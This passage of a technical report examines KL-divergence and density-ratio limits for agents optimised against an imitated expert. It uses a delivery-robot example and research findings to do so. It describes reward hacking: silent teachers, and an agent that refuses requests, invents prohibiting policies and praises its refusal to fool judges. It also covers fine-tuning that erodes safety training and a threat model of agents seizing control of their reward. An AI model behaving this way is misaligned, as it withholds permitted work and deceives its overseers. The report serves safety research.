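A limit that looks strict for one delivery can allow a lot of harm over many. Over 100 deliveries, the courier has about a 10 per cent chance of using the pedestrian zone at least once, while the quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a 63 per cent chance. The quantiliser's expected number of trips through the zone is still only ten times the courier's, because the expected trips from each delivery add up.

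Capping each choice gives much less protection when the harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a depot's loading bay jams if ten parcels in a row arrive early. The courier is early a tenth of the time, so the probability of ten early arrivals in a row is one in ten billion if the deliveries are independent. The cap on each delivery is 10, but over ten deliveries the caps multiply to ten billion. A robot that quantilises each delivery with q = 0.1 is always early, so it jams the bay every time.

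Designers can avoid the multiplication by quantilising whole sequences. The robot would rank complete sets of ten deliveries by total speed score and choose from the best tenth, so no combination could become more than ten times as common. The improvement would be much smaller, with a mean speed score per delivery of about 1.1, compared with 2.02 for separate choices and 0.80 for the courier.

If the harm is a sum over the states that the agent visits, a middle course is to cap the ratio of the agent's occupancy measure to the expert's at 1/q. The agent's expected total harm is then at most 1/q times the expert's, however many steps the task takes. The cap is a set of linear constraints on the agent's occupancy measure, and return is linear in that measure, so standard linear programming can find the best policy under the cap in a small, known environment. The cap still doesn't protect against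 harms like the jammed loading bay unless the state includes a count of recent early arrivals.

KL limits also accumulate, because the KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Fang and colleagues usually set a limit of 1 nat per token, which allows a target up to 1,000 nats from the teacher over a 1,000-token answer. At that distance, the rare-event bound for the whole answer is above 100 per cent for all but astronomically improbable events, so it guarantees almost nothing.

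### Experts who already cause harm

Both kinds of limit are relative to what the expert does. In the town where 60 per cent of couriers' trips go through the pedestrian zone, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could go through the zone on every trip without exceeding the cap. Even an agent that matched the couriers exactly would go through it on 60 per cent of trips.

The expert's expected harm must therefore be small enough that designers would accept 1/q times as much. The original courier's hidden loss averages 0.024 points per delivery. Ten times that loss is small compared with the value of the extra speed, but a hundred times is more than the speed is worth. If a single accident would be unacceptable, even a tenfold increase may be too much.

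In practice the cap applies to the fitted target, so if the fit overstates how often the expert causes some harm, the quantiliser can multiply the overstated rate. For many tasks, though, it is easier to find an expert whose harms are tolerable than to specify every harm in a reward. A company can count how often its couriers have accidents, and it already accepts that rate. It can then decide whether to accept ten times that rate, without listing every way a delivery could go wrong.

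## What if the fitted target misjudges what the expert would never do?

Suppose a careful courier never drives through the pedestrian zone, but a model fitted to this courier's records gives the zone a probability of 0.001. The model's other probabilities are those of the original courier, and the careful courier's deliveries fall into the three permitted outcomes in the same proportions. The fit is excellent, with a KL(expert || model) of −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. Yet with this model as the target, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 still uses the zone in 1 per cent of deliveries, and a robot tilted at β = 1 uses it in 2 per cent. The quantiliser's largest density ratio is 10 and the tilted robot's KL divergence is 0.22 nats when measured from the model, but both are infinite when measured from the careful courier, who never uses the zone.

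### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Training a model on the expert's records makes KL(expert || model) small, and a KL penalty makes KL(agent || model) small. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that KL(agent || expert) can still be infinite. In their example, the expert always outputs 0, while the model and the agent both output 1 with probability ε/2, where ε is any positive number up to 1. Then

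KL(expert || model) = −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε

KL(agent || model) = 0

KL(agent || expert) = ∞

The agent copies the model perfectly here, so the infinite divergence comes entirely from the model's small error.

Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two towns are each within 10 kilometres of a third, they are within 20 kilometres of each other. KL divergence does not obey it. Total variation does, but it is a poor limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that when designers cap it, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the model fits the expert perfectly. With a cap of 0.05, a robot that maximises the speed score would replace late deliveries with trips through the pedestrian zone until those trips made up 5.1 per cent of the original courier's total.

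A good fit limits how much probability the model can put on things the expert never does. That probability is at most 1 − exp(−KL(expert || model)), so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows about 1 per cent. But engineers can't calculate the divergence from the training loss alone, because the loss also includes the expert's entropy, which they don't know.

Models can also err in the opposite direction, by making the expert's behaviour look too narrow. This error caused the exploding penalties in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Non-parametric reference policies, whose complexity can grow with the data, solved the problem.

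### Situations without precedent

In familiar situations, more data steadily corrects the model. Suppose a statistician starts by treating every rate of trips through the zone as equally likely, then sees the careful courier make n deliveries without entering it. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for a trip through the zone on the next delivery. That is about one in a thousand after 1,000 deliveries and one in a million after a million. But records of ordinary days are much weaker evidence of what the courier would do in the city's first flood.

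The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns such situations. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every program that can compute predictions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs start with more weight. Each program's weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicts the expert's recorded actions, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

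Any program that predicts the courier well has a variant with one extra instruction: once the city has flooded, do whatever earns close to the highest possible speed score. The variant is Δ bits longer. Those bits describe the flood, the reward and how close to the maximum the score should come, and they include a small fixed amount of code to carry out the search. The variant therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original program's weight.

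Until the first flood, both programs make identical predictions, so no record can change the ratio of their weights. Every program in the mixture has a variant like this. When the flood comes, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them predict the same score-maximising behaviour. For any sequence of actions x after the flood,

imitator's probability of x ≥ 2^(−Δ) × maximiser's probability of x

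Taking logarithms and averaging over the maximiser's actions gives

KL(maximiser || imitator) ≤ Δ log 2

or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.) If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the variants hold about a millionth of the weight, and a robot can switch to maximising its score for 13.9 nats.

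The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, however long the robot goes on maximising afterwards. An instruction of 200 bits would add 139 nats, which is only 0.14 nats per delivery over 1,000 deliveries. The robot can also save its whole KL budget for the flood by imitating the model exactly until then.

The theorem shows that some policy within a modest KL limit earns nearly the highest possible reward, so an optimiser that finds the best policy within that limit will score at least as well. This would not matter if the highest-scoring behaviour were harmless, but Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that every policy with nearly maximal reward is dangerous when a very capable agent could seize control of its own reward.

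A density-ratio cap on whole trajectories would keep the maximising behaviour rare, as it does any other event that is rare under the model.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The length of the training record does not appear in the bound. A longer record matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in your last month with the simplest one in your second month of life.

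They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step, which has never happened before and can be very easy to describe. For example, the record passes a power of two every time it doubles in length. Describing 2^n mostly requires describing n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. After a billion deliveries n is about 30, and after a trillion it is about 40, so a thousand times more data adds less than half a bit.

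Solomonoff induction gives some weight to a program that changes its behaviour when a round number is passed, although this is an artificial kind of novelty and most people would find such a program absurd. The more practical concern is that simple events, such as floods, keep occurring for the first time. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

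### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, wrote the student's replies. A smaller model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the fitted model, so the KL limit restricted how far the teacher's text could depart from what Mixtral would have written in that role.

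The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to restrain the agent stopped it from learning at all. They then built a policy with a KL budget for the whole conversation and gradually raised that budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

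The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are short, so many more of them fit into 256 tokens. The first few silences used most of the budget. They also set a simple pattern in the transcript that Mixtral tended to continue, so further silence used almost none. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Those with 10 nats did not have enough budget for this and did not always get an empty reply, but they used almost their whole budget trying.

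GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the average divergence per token halved. The teacher's share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when divergence per token is low, so they advise engineers to track the total divergence.

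The agent's silence was plausibly also far from what real teachers write, but nobody measured this. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always choose a behaviour that the model produces in one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training shows a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing trained Mixtral. The inference is weaker for an agent that was not always silent. A budget of 20 nats would allow a behaviour found in one of 485 million conversations even if the model were perfect, so the 20-nat result is weaker evidence about errors in the fit.

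The experiment supports only part of the theory, showing that an optimiser can steer a predictive model into a simple, unusual pattern for a small initial penalty. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. The experiment did not test that step, since silence is simple regardless of the reward. A silent teacher is rude and unhelpful but not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues write that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

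A tighter limit can prevent exploits, but it often reduces useful learning too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a heavier KL penalty suppressed a model's exploitation of its grader but also kept its accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

### Do real models resemble the ideal imitator?

Solomonoff induction cannot run on any computer. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) briefly proves that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of no more than 50 per cent. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg is also sceptical of treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning.

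*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested this idea by having 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict the next digit in sequences generated by a known class of programs. The models gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class produces, which fits the first step of Cohen and colleagues' argument.

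The models did not otherwise behave like the ideal mixture. A mixture that gives a tenth of its weight to a predictor can never trail that predictor by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model trailed a simple predictor based on digit counts by more than that, with the best 4.5 bits behind and the median 36.5. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the simple predictor less than a tenth of its weight, but others kept falling further behind.

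These results make it unsafe to apply the theorem's numbers to language models. But they don't remove the underlying problem, which requires only that a fitted model assigns enough probability to some simple behaviour the expert would never show.

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the paper also objected that staying close to human behaviour stops being useful once an AI has to do something people can't. One argued that people can recognise good results further outside their experience than they can recognise normal behaviour. For example, curing malaria would deserve a high reward even if some steps were unlike anything a person would do. This is a fair objection to using imitation as the only guide, but it depends on the reward remaining correct in unfamiliar situations. Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture make a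 classifier give the wrong answer, and suggested also checking whether a high-level summary of the agent's text looks normal.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary fitted model with the pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator also considers many possible models of the expert and ranks them by weight. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the expert to choose.

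Suppose that after the flood, two models of the courier are still plausible.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Take the hill road | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Use the pedestrian zone | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the courier | – | – | 0.20 |

The pessimistic imitator gives the zone zero probability because model A does. An ordinary average of the two models would give it some probability, which an optimiser could amplify.

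The guarantee follows from taking the minimum. If the true expert is among the plausible models, then for every action

imitator's probability ≤ expert's probability

The pessimistic imitator's probabilities are no higher than the expert's, and lowering the second distribution's probabilities can only increase a KL divergence, so KL(agent || imitator) is at least KL(agent || expert). Any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the expert. If the expert never does something, neither does an agent with a finite divergence from the imitator. Likewise, a cap on the agent's density ratio to the imitator also holds for its density ratio to the expert.

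Choosing a small α makes it likely that the expert stays among the plausible models. The probability that the expert ever drops out is at most α divided by the expert's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million keeps the risk to at most 1 per cent. An agent under this limit must also be free to decline to act, since the imitator may give every action a very low probability.

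A smaller α also leads to more requests for help, because more models remain plausible and they disagree more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubed request probabilities over all time is, on average, at most

(number of actions) × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

where w is the expert's initial weight. Requests therefore become rare but may never stop. If their probability fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still make about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

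The bound is too loose for planning. With four actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, it is about 10²⁰. In practice the imitator may need far less help, as in a toy simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, in about 4 per cent of the cases that needed a recommendation. No client left because of unsuitable recommendations. However, the half million models included the true expert, which they probably would not in real applications.

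The guarantee's greatest weakness is its assumption that one of the models in the set matches the expert exactly, which may not be true of a person. Designers also have to estimate the expert's initial weight to choose α. No one has tested a KL limit based on the pessimistic imitator, because Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate the imitator. They suggest training several models and using the lowest of their probabilities, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the models may all miss the same possibility.

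The method also limits how far the agent can exceed the expert. If the courier would never use the new towpath, the robot can't choose it either. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) introduced the pessimistic approach for agents that maximise reward. It also offers only informal arguments that such an agent would outperform its human mentor.

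### Partial substitutes

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a practical method that also relies on the lowest probabilities. It combines k existing models, of which at least s should be safe, without needing to know which ones. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

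The method gives no answer if it rejects R answers in a row. Kalai and colleagues prove that its chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With s = 1, the method uses only the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does.

A test of consensus sampling used three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no unsafe pictures for 30 prompts, and the share of prompts that got no picture fell from 37 per cent with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12 per cent. Long texts are harder, because even safe language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same text, and the method would then almost always return no answer.

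The method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) always returns an answer, even if it has to choose one it rejected. This adds to its risk bound the chance that all R answers are rejected multiplied by the chance that the returned answer is unsafe. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of acceptance, 100 attempts all fail about 90 per cent of the time. Acceptance is least likely when the models disagree, so the protection is weakest when asking for help would be most useful.

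An agent can also judge novelty by comparing its current state with earlier ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states can approach the mentor's average performance while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state remains useful in similar states. The bound on the agent's total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten. Because the result compares the agent's performance with the mentor's, it does not show how to exceed the expert safely.

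Engineers who already use a KL penalty could measure it from several fitted models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that reverse KL penalties towards several models are equivalent to one penalty towards their weighted geometric mean, the same kind of blend that DemoDICE aims for. This mean is less strict than the pessimistic imitator's minimum unless one of the models gives an outcome zero probability. If two models give the pedestrian zone probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, their geometric mean before rescaling is 0.001. With forward KL, the derivation in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) leads to the ordinary average instead, which gives some probability to any outcome that even one model allows.

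Cutting off improbable tokens is simpler still. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as a smoothed version of the true distribution, with some probability spread over tokens that should have none. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that a cutoff can remove all such tokens if the model's errors are small enough. If the model never underestimates the log-probability of a possible token by more than 0.01, a cutoff of 1 per cent is enough.

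Cutoffs in reinforcement learning are usually much lower. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) removes tokens that are less than about 1/440,000 as likely as the most likely token, to keep training stable rather than for safety. An agent could still combine permitted tokens into text that no expert would write.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still aims for a full Bayesian prediction, but for a system that predicts and screens for harm and is not rewarded for the effects of its predictions. This removes the optimiser that would exploit the model's leftover probabilities during training. The system handles approximation errors by using safety margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is large. However, its safety theorem measures harm by the ideal Bayesian prediction, and the paper leaves open whether finite data would be enough for that prediction to reflect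 the relevant dangers.

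## How is the allowed distance chosen, and what shows that it is too large?

A better model of the expert makes a limit on distance more meaningful, but someone still has to choose the limit. For the delivery robot, true value peaks near β = 1.76, which we know only because the example lists the true value of every outcome. Designers of real systems have to measure how true value changes as the agent moves away from its starting point, usually with an expensive judge as a proxy for true value. In most of the available measurements, the agent is a language model and its starting version takes the expert's place.

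### The first curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

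Write d for the square root of KL(agent || starting model). Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (10 nats).

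Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning, so the peak came at a greater distance. For example, if a/b rises from 2.5 to 3 with a fixed, the peak moves from 20 to 55 nats and becomes 37 per cent higher. Making the agent five times larger hardly moved the peak.

An allowed distance that suits one training method may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

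### Curves from newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. More recent experiments show that the gold score doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models with a KL penalty of 0.005 and measured the share of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run this share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600, while the gold score levelled off around step 370. Across the four combinations of model and proxy, the final share was between 41 and 66 per cent.

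A model's behaviour can change seriously while its gold score stays flat. The usual test prompts rarely contained questions without an answer, so Wang and colleagues also asked their models about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 83 and 95 per cent before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so less often, but left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

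The gold judge can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, every agent eventually over-optimised, though a larger judge delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

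When the researchers read the answers, they found that one agent had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that prohibited it, and praise its own refusal. GPT-4.1, a different judge, preferred this agent's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

How much KL a proxy can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

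gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that the budget should grow with log M. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold score closely followed √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. If p is 1, the rule roughly doubles the budget for that 500-fold increase in data, and the possible gain rises by about 40 per cent. The rule is a sensible starting point for ordinary scoring noise, but it doesn't cover errors that more comparisons wouldn't reveal, such as a speed score that overrates the pedestrian zone.

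Designers can also forecast the start of the curve before training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human ratings as A√KL + B × KL, and estimate A and B from a few hundred items, each rated by several people. For the courier, the formula gives 0.68√KL − 0.57 × KL. At 0.05 nats it predicts a gain in true value of 0.12, close to the actual 0.10. At 0.22 nats it predicts a gain of 0.19, but the robot is 0.04 worse than the courier. Choi and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to 0.10 nats. In a real training run, the gain was about half that of the ideal tilt.

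### Forgetting and lost safety training

An agent that improves at one task can get worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The model lost little of its earlier ability with reinforcement learning and much more with training on fixed answers, even when both methods reached the same score on the new task.

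KL(starting model || trained model), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. In the image experiment, KL in the reverse direction explained 93 per cent, total variation 80 per cent, and the size of the weight change at most 58 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would move the image model least. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that distance matters more than the training method.

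Other results show a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and more KL did not always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models trained on one of two datasets often forgot less when the KL was larger, though each correlation was based on only six models. One explanation comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), whose bound on forgetting uses the KL divergence on the old task. Limiting the divergence on the new task therefore helps only if the two tasks have similar data.

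Further training can undo safety training especially quickly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models at first resisted every attack in a test of harmful requests. After they were trained further on 100 harmless examples, more than 52 per cent of attacks succeeded, even when the researchers had picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary fine-tuning degrades safety even while the model stays close to its starting point.

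Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers may harm safety less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) bounds the change in safety by the covariance between safety and success at the task, so safety does not change if the two are independent. This is the covariance rule for tilted targets, with safety as the true value and success as the reward.

### Training without a KL penalty

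Many recent recipes for teaching models to reason have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) omits it, and *UloRL* (2025) follows. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that they omit it because a model may acceptably move far from its starting point while it learns to reason. A program can check a mathematical answer, so the designers worry less about errors in the reward. DAPO still clips each update, which discourages large changes from the most recent version of the model, but many small updates can add up to a large distance from the original.

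Designers have a reason to keep some penalty in long training runs. *Frontier Learning* (2026) normally sets the penalty's weight to zero but uses 0.0001 in its 500-step runs to keep the model's answers varied. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty for stability, but periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the agent because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training.

Each replacement of the reference also weakens the constraint to stay close to the original expert, as each round of reweighting did in Pfrommer and colleagues' method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that k stages with weight β should ideally give the same result as a single stage with weight β/k. In the paper's experiments, however, replacing the reference gave a higher true reward than a single stage with a similar proxy reward, so the result also depends on the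 path taken in training.

An automatic check removes one reason for the KL penalty, but only for what it checks. A correct final answer doesn't show whether the model has lost safety training, and the checker may have loopholes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes that a KL penalty limits how much the model changes, but not in what direction. The penalty keeps exploitation of the checker rare only if the starting model rarely exploits it and the KL divergence is small.

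### Penalty, budget or early stopping

A penalty is the easiest limit to add, but designers can't tell from its weight how far the agent will go. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on the KL the agent had reached, so a penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Wang and colleagues found more benefit from a penalty. With a weight of 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05, though these were single runs. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), models trained with the same weight performed differently depending on how the code estimated the penalty and where it applied it.

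Early stopping uses true value more directly, provided the held-out judge is good. But Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that picking the most aggressive version that still looks safe favours versions whose risk happens to appear lower in the data than it is. Designers therefore need fresh data to evaluate the version they pick.

A hard budget on the distance doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. It also has the strongest theoretical support, because bounds on rare events need a known maximum distance. The budget should cover the whole episode, since even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. That is the smaller of the two budgets at which Cohen and colleagues' agents learned to say nothing.

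Per-token measurements still help show where the change occurs. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared language models trained on telecommunications data with versions that had never had safety training. On harmful prompts, the two differed strongly in the first few tokens and then quickly converged, so the remaining effects of safety training were almost entirely at the start of the answer. A change of 5 nats in those tokens would average only 0.005 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) accordingly gives the tokens most relevant to safety more weight in its KL penalty.

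An average over situations can also hide large departures from the expert. If the agent departs by 5 nats in one situation in a hundred and otherwise copies the expert, the average is 0.05 nats. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports separate KL curves for safety prompts and general prompts. After safety training, its model had changed a lot on the safety prompts and very little on the others. Further training that undid the safety training could also barely show on general prompts.

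Some designers vary the limit by situation, but for a different purpose. *FG-ExPO* (2026) weakens the penalty on batches of questions the model usually gets wrong and strengthens it on easy ones. This makes sense when a program can check the answers, but it could be dangerous for a delivery robot, because the robot may do badly in floods and other events where the courier's records are least informative.

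### Signs that the agent has gone too far

The clearest sign that the allowed distance is too large is a proxy score that keeps rising after held-out human or expert judgement has levelled off or fallen. A sudden jump in both scores is also suspicious, as happened when Liu and colleagues' agent began producing fake policies. A person needs to read a sample of the answers, because two automatic judges gave that agent's answers high scores.

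Another sign that the allowed distance is too large is that the agent uses its KL budget quickly at the start of an episode, as with Cohen and colleagues' silent teachers. KL can also rise sharply during training. In the image-generation experiments of *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), large and unstable KL usually accompanied severe reward exploitation.

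Density ratios concentrated on a few outcomes are a warning that the average KL can miss. One measure is the effective sample size. If w is the density ratio of each expert record, it is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the ratios are equal. For 1,000 courier deliveries in the expected proportions, it is about 900 at β = 2, 560 at β = 1 and 19 at β = 0.5, because at β = 0.5 the single trip through the pedestrian zone dominates the sum. Choi and colleagues treat a small effective sample size as a reason to narrow the range of their forecasts. But a log of 1,000 deliveries has a 37 per cent chance of containing no trip through the zone, and the estimate at β = 0.5 would then be about 310, which is falsely reassuring. Designers should therefore also check the agent's own outcomes for large ratios. At β = 0.5, nearly a quarter of those outcomes would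 be trips through the zone.

It is easy to see that answers are getting longer, but harder to tell what this means. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Length was associated with only 14 to 30 per cent of the unconfirmed gain. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation in the 2024 study of direct methods, and may have made it worse. Answers also grew longer as Yang and colleagues raised λ, before training became unstable at λ = 1.5. Shrinking answers can also be a warning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to be confident in their own answers. This made some models collapse into short answers, and a KL penalty slowed the collapse only moderately.

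### From a tolerated harm rate to a density ratio

A density-ratio cap has the advantage that designers can calculate it from the harm they are willing to accept. If the expert causes a harm with probability ρ and designers will tolerate a probability h, the largest permissible ratio is

C = h/ρ

Suppose the company tolerates a trip through the pedestrian zone in 0.5 per cent of deliveries. The courier's true rate is 0.1 per cent, so C = 5, which corresponds to a quantiliser with q = 0.2. A robot using that quantiliser would have a mean true value of 1.39, compared with the courier's 0.778.

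But the company doesn't know the true rate. It has a log of 1,000 deliveries, which may contain no trips through the zone, or one, or several. The table shows the cap the company would calculate in each case. The "average guarantee" column follows a simplified form of the rule in Prinster and colleagues, which adds one imaginary harmful record to the log. The last column uses the highest harm rate compatible with the log at 95 per cent confidence.

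| Trips in the log | Chance of such a log | Cap from the observed rate | Cap with average guarantee | Cap with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 37% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.7 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

The courier is the same in every row, so luck alone moves the answer from no limit at all to a cap that rules out most improvement. A cap below 1 means that the log isn't enough to show that even copying the courier exactly would be acceptable. As data are added, the 95 per cent cap rises slowly towards the true value of 5, from 2.9 with 10 trips in 10,000 deliveries to 4.2 with 100 trips in 100,000.

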